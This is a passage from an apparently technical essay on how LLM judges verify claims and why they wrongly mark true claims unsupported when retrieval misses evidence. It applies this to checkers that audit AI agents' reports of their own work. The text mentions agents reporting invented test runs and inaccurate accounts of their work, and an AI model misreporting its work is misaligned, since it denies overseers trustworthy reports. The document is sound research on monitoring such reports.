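Pavlíček and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to help sort the 15 cases in which the judge declined, and they call the resulting categories exploratory. In most cases, the judge seems to have required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not treat "started living" as meaning "was born", or calculate a percentage from two counts in the evidence. Checking the claims in an agent's report often requires steps like these. If an agent reports that test coverage rose by six points, the log may contain only the two coverage figures,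 and the judge has to subtract them.

### When validation rules overturn the judge

The validation program in this system enforced four rules, each meant to stop the checker from giving a verdict that it could not tie to a passage. Any verdict that broke a rule became NEI. The table shows how the rules affected the judge's verdicts in the small stores.

| Rule | Verdicts changed to NEI | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
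|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must individually match the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| The evidence must cover the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passages that disagree require a "conflicting" verdict, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| For claims about what someone said, a second call checks speaker, words and time | 10 | 7 | 1 |

In the remaining nine cases, the verdict was wrong both before and after the change. Overall, the rules made ten correct verdicts wrong and corrected five wrong ones. Almost all the damage was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

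The first rule is the most worrying for agent reports. In two cases, two passages together established a claim. The judge correctly answered "supported" and marked each passage as partial support, but the rule required a single passage that fully supported the claim, so the final verdict was NEI. The claim that all 212 tests passed after the last edit would also get an NEI verdict, because no single event in the log proves it.

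The same rule also hid useful information. One false claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge's reasoning and its label for the passage both treated the evidence as refuting the claim, but its verdict field contained "supported". Because of this mismatch, the program changed the verdict to NEI. In all five such cases, taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have given the right answer.

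The rule about who said what did the most harm, partly because a list of reporting verbs triggered it. It treated the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" as a quotation, since "states" can be a verb. In a checker of agent reports, "the README now states the minimum Python version" could trigger a similar rule, making it look for a speaker. Pavlíček and colleagues accept that such a trigger is a defect. They found it only because they had saved the judge's verdict both before and after validation.

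To see whether the problem was limited to one model, the researchers gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families. Each judge returned "not enough information" (NEI) for between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported or refuted claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge from the main experiment did so least often, 17 times, while two larger models from the same family did so 37 and 28 times. Across the ten judges, the validation rules caused 85 of the 476 NEI verdicts on these claims, and the judges themselves chose NEI in the other 391. The researchers didn't check that these packets contained sufficient evidence, so some of those 391 verdicts may have been justified.

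### The same claims against the full stores

Some searches of the full stores failed. Overall accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, but the errors occurred in unexpected places.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence in packet, small store | 65 of 66 | 62 of 62 | 99 of 100 |
| Complete evidence in packet, full store | 54 of 66 | 55 of 62 | 6 of 99 |
| Accuracy, small store | 81% | 74% | 65% |
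| Accuracy, full store | 62% | 57% | 36% |
| Supported and refuted claims judged correctly, small store | 57 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 59 of 87 |
| Supported and refuted claims judged correctly, full store | 56 of 66 | 45 of 62 | 34 of 87 |
| NEI claims judged correctly, small store | 24 of 34 | 25 of 31 | 6 of 7 |
| NEI claims judged correctly, full store | 6 of 34 | 8 of 31 | 1 of 7 |

On the Wikipedia claims, missing evidence barely lowered accuracy on the supported and refuted claims, so it did not simply produce false NEI verdicts. The search failed to deliver complete evidence for 12 of the 66 FEVER claims that had any, but the number judged correctly fell only from 57 to 56. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy was on claims that the annotators had labelled NEI.

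A difference of one claim isn't meaningful here. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same setup twice on the full stores, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims and still changed 32 verdicts. The drop on NEI claims, from 49 of 65 correct to 14, is much too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

The small stores probably made NEI claims too easy. For 39 of the 65, the store contained nothing about the subject, so the judge had little reason to call the claim supported or refuted, and it got only one of the 39 wrong. The full Wikipedia has pages on many related subjects. With those pages in the packet, the judge called the claim supported or refuted in 48 of the 51 cases marked wrong, and the other three were technical failures. It may have treated loosely related passages as evidence. Or it may have found real evidence that FEVER's annotators had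 missed, as Kolli and colleagues' reannotation suggests. The researchers did not examine these verdicts, so we can't tell how many were errors.

Developers of report checkers could easily make the same mistake. A checker tested on short, hand-picked log extracts may seem very good at recognizing unsupported claims, because the extracts contain nothing that resembles the missing evidence. In a real log of 4,000 events, the same checker may mistake one of a dozen earlier test runs for a final run that never happened.

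Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the system on 714 Wikipedia claims they had not used before, and the search did worse on these. Among claims with annotated evidence, a complete set of annotated sentences reached the packet for 108 of 144 FEVER claims and 201 of 344 FEVER 2.0 claims, so the miss rates were 25% and 42%. The published accuracies imply that the judge was right on about 124 of the 144 FEVER claims, so it reached at least 16 of those correct verdicts without a complete set.

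There are two likely reasons. Wikipedia often states the same fact in several places, and the annotators marked only some of them, so the packet may have contained a good substitute. The judge may also have remembered the fact from training, despite instructions not to use memorised knowledge. The published results don't separate these explanations.

The AVeriTeC results showed the pattern one would expect from missing evidence. With the full stores, the judge was right on 20 of the 66 refuted claims, down from 42 with the small stores, and on 14 of the 21 supported claims, down from 17. This comparison is less clean than the one for Wikipedia because the small stores held the annotators' own answers, written with the verdict in view, while the full stores held raw web pages. For 60 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, at least one cited page was missing from the collection,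 so no search could have recovered everything. Among the 39 claims with all their cited pages present, correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13, and every cited page reached the packet for only six. Retrieval misses probably account for much of this loss, but we can't say how much came from raw pages being harder to read.

### What the judge does when all the evidence is missing

The full stores mix complete misses with partial ones, and some packets contain substitutes for the marked evidence. A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), isolates the complete miss. It tested the same 9-billion-parameter model on 300 AVeriTeC claims (105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 conflicting). Each claim had two packets of equal size, one with the annotated evidence and some distractors (passages written for other claims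 on similar topics) and one with only distractors.

With the evidence, the judge decided 203 claims (as supported, refuted or conflicting). Without it, the judge decided 43 and answered "not enough information" (NEI) on the other 257. Missing all the evidence therefore usually led to an undecided verdict and rarely to a wrong accusation.

Without evidence, the judge gave only 11 "supported" verdicts in the whole test, so it labeled at most 11 of the 105 supported claims correctly. With the evidence, it got 72 of them right. A training reward given only for claims judged supported would lose nearly all of its signal without the evidence, even if each NEI verdict was reasonable.

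Of the 43 decided verdicts, 27 matched the reference label, so they were not random guesses. The judge may have drawn on memory, or some of the distractors may have been relevant. Distractors can also mislead. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one packet included a passage about a prank website called React 365. Both judges tested on that packet correctly declined to decide, but a more elaborate procedure, in which several model calls propose and audit findings, accepted the passage as proof that the claim was false. An agent's log contains many coincidences like this, such as the same number of passing tests in two different projects.

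A larger judge from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, was more cautious when the evidence was missing but did worse when it was present. It decided on only 21 claims without evidence, but with the annotated evidence it answered NEI on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims named two men who had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The larger judge was following its instructions, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers had developed those instructions with the smaller model, so a prompt written for the larger one might give a different result. With this prompt, a developer who chose the judge by its caution in the no-evidence test would have picked the one that rejected accurate claims more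 often.

### Are agent logs different?

Training often gives a model some information about public facts before it receives any evidence. Kolli and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label 1,000 supported or refuted FEVER claims from memory, and its F1 score was 0.80, against 0.50 for random answers. Memory seems to help less with the claims that fact-checkers investigate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o without evidence was 53% accurate on AVeriTeC's development set, where always answering "refuted" would score 61%. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, because AVeriTeC has four labels and this sample of FEVER claims had two, but they fit the results from the full stores, where verdicts stayed accurate on Wikipedia claims and became less accurate on AVeriTeC claims.

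A judge's training data contains no record of whether this particular agent ran `pytest` after its last edit. The only evidence of the test run may be a single tool result, whereas Wikipedia may repeat a fact on several pages. I therefore infer that a retrieval miss is more likely to cause an accurate claim to be judged unsupported when the evidence is in an agent's log than in fact verification. None of these studies tested this. The fault test by Sanayei and colleagues, in which hiding the log sharply raised false alarms, is consistent with this inference, but it included no encyclopedic claims for comparison.

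The difference may not be large. The companion study used public claims, and a judge with strict instructions still gave almost no "supported" verdicts once the evidence was gone. If judges ignore what they remember about public claims, then having no memory of the events in a log puts log claims at little disadvantage. Some report claims can also be checked in more than one way, such as through a file that still exists and a log entry showing its creation. A judge might also accept a log claim without evidence because it is plausible, such as "I ran the tests", since coding agents nearly always run some tests. That would reduce false unsupported verdicts, but it would also lead the judge to accept claims about invented test runs.

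A fairly simple experiment could settle this. A researcher would collect accurate report claims whose proof someone has located in the log, along with supported FEVER claims, and show each claim to the same judge twice. The first time, the judge would see the proof. The second time, it would instead see other passages from the same log or Wikipedia page, after a check that none of them proves the claim. The researcher would then compare the share of log claims and FEVER claims whose verdict changes from supported to unsupported. If my inference is right, that share should be clearly higher for the log claims.

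Adding encyclopedic claims about events after the judge's training cutoff would show how much of any difference comes from memory. Adding false versions of the log claims, such as "all 212 tests passed" when three had failed, would show whether the judge is guessing, because a judge that guesses from plausibility without the proof will accept the true and false versions about equally often.

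## What attribution and long-form factuality evaluations show

People wrote or collected the claims in FEVER and AVeriTeC, whereas two other lines of research evaluate text written by language models, which is closer to an agent's report. *Attribution evaluation* checks whether the source cited for a claim supports it. *Long-form factuality evaluation* splits a whole answer, such as a biography, into claims and has to find evidence for each one. A judge that wrongly rejects a claim in the first task has usually misread the source. In the second task, the search may also have failed to find the source.

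### When the judge already has the source

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, which sorts the citations of AI search engines into three classes. A claim is *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *contradictory* if it conflicts with the reference, and *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information to settle it. Earlier work had mostly used either two labels or degrees of support.

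"Extrapolatory" is the single-source counterpart of "unsupported". To create training examples for this label, Yue and colleagues paired correct answers with documents that a keyword search had returned but did not contain the answer. One example pairs an article about *thorn*, a letter of the Old English alphabet, with the statement that Paul was the apostle with a thorn in his side. The statement is accurate and "extrapolatory" is the right label, so the example is in effect an artificial retrieval miss.

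*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) returned to two labels to combine seven datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even after training on this task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% on F1 averaged over the two labels. The researchers also examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training when asked to reason step by step. In 66% of them, the model had mishandled a detail such as a date, a name or a logical connection. Among the detail errors in which it rejected a supported claim, it had misread or overlooked evidence in about 46% and failed to draw a necessary inference in 39%.

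Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators had more information than the model. They had picked the excerpts from web pages that they could read in full, and they usually judged an answer's claims in order, so earlier claims gave them context for later ones. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The excerpt said that Ireland had last been in "the finals" 24 years before a possible appearance in 2026, which gives 2002, but it didn't name the competition. The annotators marked the claim as supported and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues judged the model correct because the excerpt alone was not enough. A judge that is given a source excerpt can therefore still lack the evidence that settles a claim.

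The benchmark also shows how easily a judge can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. The table gives results for GPT-4 without task-specific training, with the published shares of all claims converted into shares of each class.

| Dataset | Supported claims rejected, direct answer | Supported claims rejected, reasoning first | Unsupported claims accepted, direct answer | Unsupported claims accepted, reasoning first |
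|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 16% | 28% | 66% | 53% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 7% | 17% | 66% | 39% |
| AttributedQA | 6% | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| LFQA | 8% | 10% | 46% | 30% |
| BEGIN | 4% | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 2% | 17% | 28% | 16% |
| HAGRID | 6% | 10% | 48% | 37% |

Reasoning before answering made GPT-4 accept fewer unsupported claims but reject more supported ones on all seven datasets. Stricter instructions had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, with little gain in overall accuracy. Telling a judge to check every detail is therefore likely to produce more false "unsupported" verdicts, even when the search finds all the relevant evidence.

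These models are now several generations old. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied newer but much smaller verifiers. Their own 1-billion-parameter verifier was often overcautious on scientific claims. Of its errors on these claims, 41.4% came from requiring the document to state every part of the claim explicitly. For instance, it rejected a supported claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On general claims, its most common error was accepting an unsupported claim because it shared words with the document.

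A specialised verifier with 7 billion parameters rejected "Water boils at 100C" when the document gave the boiling point as 212F. The smaller verifier correctly accepted the claim, although its written reasoning equated 100C with 100F at one point. Both performed close to chance on mathematical claims. A frontier model would probably avoid most of these mistakes, but developers have a reason to use small judges because a checker must judge so many claims.

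Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the kind of reasoning nine verification datasets require. Most claims needed only a matching passage, and no dataset required step-by-step checking in more than about 0.9% of cases. Their sample excludes the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o mini disagreed with the dataset's label, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. Still, a judge's high score on these datasets is weak evidence that it can confirm a claim like "test coverage rose by six points" from two coverage figures.

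### How factuality scores label a claim they can't confirm

Long-form factuality evaluations add a search for evidence, and the best-known ones don't distinguish contradicted claims from those for which no evidence is found. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies and measured the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. Their "Not-supported" label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims for which it offers no evidence.

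Human annotators could look anywhere in Wikipedia. The automatic version retrieves five passages from the page about the biography's subject, then asks a model to judge the fact true or false, even if none of the passages is relevant.

The researchers analysed 30 wrong verdicts from the version that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 21 cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In five, other passages led the model to the wrong verdict, and in only one it misjudged the right passage. Most of ChatGPT's errors were in accepting facts that the annotators had marked unsupported, so the 21 cases should not be read as 21 accurate facts marked unsupported. A smaller judge accepted that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia calls him Canadian. With only two labels available, the judge has to choose one even when evidence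 is missing, and it often marks a plausible claim as supported.

People also gave false unsupported verdicts. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts from the search engine Perplexity that annotators had labelled "Not-supported". In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. Seven labels were based on a lack of any mention. For example, the page about the actor Kang Ji-hwan did not say that he had donated to charity. Three labels were wrong, typically because the evidence was not on the subject's own page. For example, the page about the newspaper *Românul* confirms that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but his own page does not. The automatic version of the evaluation would also miss this evidence because it searches only the subject's page.

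In a separate check, the researchers searched the whole web for support for 30 facts about little-known people that had been judged unsupported. Three had support, including a memoir's title, which they found in Google Books. That is 10%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe how SAFE extracts claims, rewrites them to resolve vague references, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. They found that the last step also drops some verifiable claims. These claims get no verdict, so they can't appear in a count of false unsupported verdicts.

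VeriScore, the alternative proposed by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that a search could plausibly settle. It uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge the titles, links and short text snippets of up to ten results. The researchers first had people label 320 claims using this evidence:

| Label from the search results | Claims | VeriScore's final label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | supported |
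| Contradicted | 9 | unsupported |
| Inconclusive, at least one part neither supported nor contradicted | 128 | unsupported |
| Inconclusive, results conflict | 7 | unsupported |

Song and colleagues merged the last three rows because contradictions were rare and because the models they tried as judges did worse with three labels. As a result, 135 of the 144 unsupported claims (94%) were merely inconclusive. In a close look at 40 claims that VeriScore had marked unsupported, they found no direct contradictions. Usually the snippets left out part of the claim or the connection between its parts. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from such a verdict whether the model invented the claim.

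### Newer audits of search-based scores

Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also scored long answers with it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but they warn that the evaluation is fragile because it relies on a search and on a model as judge. VeriScore also credits supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. Filtering these out lowered precision, the share of an answer's claims that count as supported, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

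Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, some of which use factuality scores as rewards. Changing either the evidence source or the judge affected the results more than any training method did. If the same holds for agent reports, a developer who changes the checker's search between two versions of an agent could mistake the effect of the new search for a change in the agent's honesty.

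*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) separates finding evidence from reading it, using 50 outdated claims about sport. When the models had to pick the relevant page from search results, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases and gpt-oss-20b in 11 of 47. gemma-4-31b had opened no pages in any of its 14 failures. With the same page already in the prompt, the counts fell to 0 of 50 and 1 of 50. These results show that a search can list the right page and the judge may still never see its contents. The errors are false acceptances, so they don't measure how often judges reject accurate claims.

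*Trification* (2025), a fact-checking system that plans its searches in steps, had a similar problem. Of only ten errors examined by hand, seven came from the search engine, including three where it failed to find relevant evidence. For one soldier, the system confirmed that he had been a gunner but not that he had served in the two battles named in the claim.

Searches that fail to find enough evidence usually still return some pages. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from models' answers. Annotators marked 29.2% of them "not enough information", but only two claims in the whole set had no candidate pages. A checker that flags only empty searches as unreliable would therefore flag almost none of these cases.

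For each claim, the researchers ran one query, kept up to ten pages from approved websites, and excluded PDF files, so they would have missed evidence in an official report published only as a PDF. Niwa and colleagues partly allow for annotators missing evidence. If one annotator backs a verdict with evidence, that verdict overrides "not enough information" from the other two. A majority vote would have discarded evidence that only one person noticed.

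The most relevant audit for agent reports is *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), which covers systems that carry out research and write up the results. A first audit with a fixed budget left 198 records unverifiable. GPT-6 Astra then reassessed all of them with a wider search that included the web:

| Outcome of the wider search | XCIENTIST | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
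| Supported | 22 | 113 |
| Drifted from the evidence | 1 | 34 |
| Still unresolved | 3 | 25 |
| Total | 26 | 172 |

The second audit changed 135 of the 198 records (68%) to supported. It could use outside sources, so the 68% doesn't measure how much evidence the first search missed in its own store. The new labels are not fully reliable. Human reviewers kept 14 of the automated labels on 20 selected records, though they could also retrieve evidence that the automated audit had lacked. Even so, treating all 198 records as failures would have penalised many claims that a longer search supported.

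### What carries over to an agent's log

VeriScore gives the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which no evidence is found. Its sample had only nine contradicted claims, few enough to ignore when comparing general factuality. In an agent's report, however, a rare contradiction may matter more than any other result. A checker that copied VeriScore's label could not distinguish a claim contradicted by three failing tests from one for which the search found nothing.

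Claims also lose their context when a checker splits a report. Song and colleagues criticise FActScore for extracting claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which omits the person's name that a search would need. The equivalent in an agent's report is "It passed on the second attempt." The evidence is against solving this by showing the judge the whole report. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding the question or the full response did not improve GPT-3.5's verdicts, partly because the model began to judge whether the evidence answered the question. Niwa and colleagues found that adding both lowered the scores of all four open models they tested. It is probably safer to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, as in "The database migration passed on the second attempt."

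Turning a claim into a question can lose context too. Min and colleagues turned the supported fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" The answer came back as "Vice President", and the fact was rejected because that didn't match "architect", although both were correct. A checker that turns a claim about the final test run into "How many tests passed?" could likewise find the total from an earlier run and reject an accurate claim.

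Fixed search limits can also affect checks of agent reports. One such limit is searching only one likely location. FActScore searches only the subject's page, and a checker might similarly search only the main agent's log when the proof is in a subagent's. Reading only the first few search results is also risky. In VeriScore's human study, the first result was informative 35.6% of the time, and the sixth to ninth results were still informative 27% to 29% of the time.

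The main difference is that a log is finite. Nobody can search the whole web, but a program can scan all 4,000 events for `pytest` without ranking them or stopping at ten matches. If it finds nothing, the string does not occur in the log. This doesn't prove that no tests ran, because the agent could have started them with `make test`. But if the log is complete and the search covers every way of running the tests, finding no match can be evidence against the claim in a way that a Wikipedia page's omission of an actor's donations cannot.

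A "not found" verdict should specify what the checker searched. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks the numbers in papers by AI research agents, annotators choose "Not found" when no entry in the available artifacts supports a number. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of rankings in AI search, also recommends distinguishing claims that fail against adequate evidence from cases where the evidence packet was inadequate.

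Searching the whole store helps only if the store is complete. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched their full collections, the system made 85 errors on claims that had reference evidence. In 37 cases the evidence was not in the store, and in another 28 it was there but the search did not retrieve it. An agent's developer controls what the log records, so missing evidence should be easier to prevent in a log than on the web. In the audit of AI scientists, five unverifiable records became supported after someone recovered the files showing how the experiments had run or what they had measured.

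## Measuring how many "unsupported" verdicts are wrong

A log is finite, so someone can reread it and count the evidence a checker missed. The share of "unsupported" verdicts that are wrong depends on both how well the checker searches and how many of the agent's claims are true.

### How the share of true claims affects the result

Suppose a checker receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and have evidence in the log and 100 are false. Its search finds the evidence for 85% of the true claims. The checker marks the other 15% "unsupported", along with 95% of the false claims. That makes 230 "unsupported" verdicts, 135 on true claims and 95 on false ones, so 59% of them are wrong.

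If $t$ is the share of claims that are true, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the share of false claims flagged, then

$$\text{share of "unsupported" verdicts that are wrong} = \frac{t\,m}{t\,m + (1-t)\,f}$$

This assumes that the judge never rejects good evidence once it has it. With $f$ fixed at 95%, the formula gives:

| Miss rate | 50% of claims true | 70% true | 90% true | 98% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
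| 2% | 2% | 5% | 16% | 51% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 32% | 72% |
| 15% | 14% | 27% | 59% | 89% |
| 30% | 24% | 42% | 74% | 94% |

The share of false claims flagged matters much less. If the checker caught only 80% of them, the 59% would rise to 63%.

The share of "unsupported" verdicts that are wrong can therefore rise even when the number of wrong verdicts falls. If a developer cuts the miss rate from 15% to 5% while the agent goes from 90% to 98% true claims, the share rises from 59% to 72%, but the number of wrong verdicts per 1,000 claims falls from 135 to 49. A developer should track both figures.

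Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured a similar effect in systems that search a document collection before answering each question in a conversation. Some evaluations of such systems assume that a search missed the answer if it returned none of the documents that the dataset lists as relevant. This assumption was right 68% of the time with the weakest of four search methods, but only 10% of the time with the strongest. Accuracy fell partly because better searches rarely missed the answer (misses fell from 386 to 42 out of 858), so most of the searches still judged to have missed it had actually found it. The rest of the decline came from the dataset's lists, which left out many documents that contained the answer.

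### Auditing a sample of verdicts

To measure the error rate directly, a developer can draw a random sample of "unsupported" verdicts, say 200, and have an auditor look for the evidence again. The auditor can be a person or a model with a far larger budget than the checker. The auditor searches the complete log, including subagent records, and the environment state, and records the exact location of any evidence that establishes the claim. If the auditor finds such evidence and the claim is accurate, the verdict was wrong.

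Mixing some "supported" verdicts into the sample and hiding all the labels helps keep the auditor from expecting every search to end the same way. Kochergin and Konovalov similarly shuffled 250 sets of search results and concealed which search had produced each set.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that examining only the passages a search returned can't put a useful limit on how much evidence the search missed. A search could return identical passages from two logs, even though everything it left behind is irrelevant in one and evidence in the other. An auditor who reads only the returned passages can't tell the logs apart, so any limit that holds for both has to allow for the possibility that everything left behind is evidence.

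The paper's remedy is to sample from what the search did not return. But the proof of a single report claim may be one event among 4,000. If an auditor reads 299 randomly chosen unreturned events and none is relevant, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the unreturned events are relevant. Almost 40 relevant events could still remain, and one would be enough to prove the claim. The auditor should therefore choose verdicts at random and search the whole log for each one.

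Even a thorough auditor can miss evidence. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of the TREC-COVID search evaluation, discusses the same problem in document collections, where evaluators usually treat unjudged documents as irrelevant. It warns that the only known way to tell whether the judging went deep enough is to judge more documents. An audit can apply the same test by giving a second auditor 30 of the claims for which the first found nothing. If the second auditor finds evidence for several of them, the first auditor's count of supported claims was too low. A more thorough check is to label everything in a small sample. In *ABCD-LINK* (2025), a study of links between documents, annotators had seen only the links that a search suggested, so the researchers labelled every link in about 10% of the data to measure what the search had missed.

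Auditors also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a legal case study in which first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant. If auditors record the exact location of each piece of evidence, a second person can check their decision quickly.

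If the auditor is a model, the developer should also test whether it accepts evidence too readily. Kochergin and Konovalov did this by pairing each question with documents retrieved for a different conversation, after removing any listed as relevant to the question. One 14-billion-parameter judge never accepted these documents as sufficient and another accepted them 4% of the time, but one small judge accepted them 31% of the time. That judge would count many correct "unsupported" verdicts as wrong. A stricter test for agent logs would change a detail in the claim, such as the number of passing tests, and check that the auditor no longer finds support.

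### Finding the stage that lost the evidence

For each wrong verdict, the auditor can trace the evidence through the checker's saved files, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, and assign the error to the first stage where the evidence is incomplete. If the packet is complete, the error occurred at a later stage. The auditor puts crashes and malformed replies in a separate category.

The auditor should look for any event that supports the claim, not only the one they happened to find. In Kochergin and Konovalov's data, search results that contained none of the listed documents often still contained the answer. With their second-strongest search, 14% of these overlooked answers came from near-copies of a listed document, 13% from another part of the same page, 19% from a document listed for a different question in the conversation, and 41% from documents that the dataset's builders had included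 as wrong answers to the same question. A log has similar duplicates. A coverage run after the last edit may also print `212 passed`, and if that output is in the packet, the search succeeded even though event 3,900 is missing.

The trace shows where evidence was lost, but not whether its absence caused the wrong verdict. To find out, the developer can give the judge the right passage and run it again. If the verdict changes to "supported", the error was a retrieval miss. If it doesn't, the developer should count the error as a judging error, because the judge would have rejected the claim even with the evidence. In some of these cases the search also missed the evidence, but fixing the search alone would not correct the verdict.

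The developer should leave the rest of the packet unchanged, dropping the lowest-ranked passage only if there is no room for the added one. The developer should also rerun the old packet, since Pavlíček and colleagues found in repeated runs that a verdict can change even when the request is identical. Running both packets several times would show whether the added passage makes a consistent difference.

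An experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) shows why comparing accuracy with and without evidence is not enough. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, they had GPT-3.5 check 200 difficult claims using ten Wikipedia passages retrieved for each. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. The model was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest.

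The percentages imply 44 wrong answers, 32 of them with complete evidence, so better retrieval could probably have fixed only a minority. The gap between 80.4% and 67.6% can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because claims whose evidence is hard to find may also be harder to judge, and the 67.6% is based on only 37 claims. The right-passage test compares verdicts on the same claim, so it avoids differences in difficulty between claims.

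### Planting claims with known evidence

Auditing is slow because someone has to find the evidence for each claim. *Seeded claims* avoid that search by starting from the evidence. The developer picks events from a log, writes a true claim about each one, and runs the claims through the checker. Because the developer already knows where the proof is, a program can check whether it reached the packet. The miss rate is the share of claims whose proof didn't reach it, and the developer can calculate this rate separately for test results, file edits, sent messages and so on.

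The events have to be a random sample of the whole log. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that relevant items found by reviewing a search's own results aren't representative of relevant items in general. A developer who picks events to seed by searching for `passed` will choose events that a keyword search can find, so the measured miss rate will be too low.

The wording of the claims can bias the result in the same direction. The seeded claim "`pytest -q` reported 212 passed in 94.6s" repeats the log almost word for word, so nearly any search will find the event. An agent is more likely to report that "the full test suite passed", which shares only one word with the evidence. A model that writes the seeded claims with the log in front of it will probably reuse many of the log's names and phrases.

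One solution is to have one person describe the event in plain words and another write the claim from that description, without seeing the log. The developer can also run each claim in two wordings, one copied from the log and one paraphrased. Suppose the checker fails to find the evidence for 4% of the copied claims and 18% of the paraphrased ones. The difference is then due to wording, and better queries might remove much of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a similar stress test, in which the tester picks a fixed method of producing variants, such as paraphrases or spelling changes, and measures how often the search misses them.

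Seeded claims also have to cover complicated facts, such as the order of two events or something true of every file in a folder. True claims like these are much harder to write than "the agent edited `config.py`", but a test built only from simple claims would be a poor guide to the claims in an actual report.

The test also can't detect events missing from the log, because every seeded event comes from the log. To find those, the developer needs a separate record, such as a scripted run whose actions are known beforehand.

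Adding a false version of each claim, for example with 214 passing tests instead of 212, shows how often the checker flags false claims. This rate is $f$ in the formula above.

### Estimating misses from two searches

A developer can also estimate the number of missed claims without an exhaustive search, using *capture-recapture*. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

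Here, two different searches look for evidence for the same set of claims. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of claims for which each search finds valid evidence, and let $b$ be the number for which both do. If the searches succeed and fail independently, the estimated number of claims with evidence is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{b}$$

Suppose a keyword search finds evidence for 600 of 1,000 claims, a search by meaning finds it for 500, and both find it for 400. The estimated number of claims with evidence is $600 \times 500 / 400 = 750$. Together the searches found evidence for 700, so they should have missed it for about 50. The keyword search's estimated miss rate is 20%, because it found evidence for 600 of the 750. The overlap gives the same rate, because the keyword search missed 100 of the 500 claims for which the other search found evidence.

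The estimate is accurate only if the two searches are independent, which is doubtful for logs. Suppose 900 claims have evidence, but the evidence for 150 of them is in subagent records that neither search can open. The searches are independent on the other 750. Every count stays the same, so the formula still gives 750 and leaves out all 150. The keyword search's estimated miss rate is therefore still 20%, although its real miss rate is 33%.

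A claim that is hard for both searches leaves no trace in the counts. The general reason is in a rule that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use to combine searches:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

In the example, the search by meaning misses 400 of the 900 claims (44%), but it misses 200 of the 300 claims that the keyword search misses (67%). Capture-recapture assumes that these two rates are equal. When searches tend to miss the same claims, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low. If instead one search covers mainly the main agent's log and the other mainly the subagents' records, they will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

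*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes four ways of screening research papers that all rejected the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers in full. A later run with another model kept 13 of the 209. On a second look at their titles and abstracts, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have been read in full. Those two may not have been relevant either, but agreement among the four methods was not enough to rule them out.

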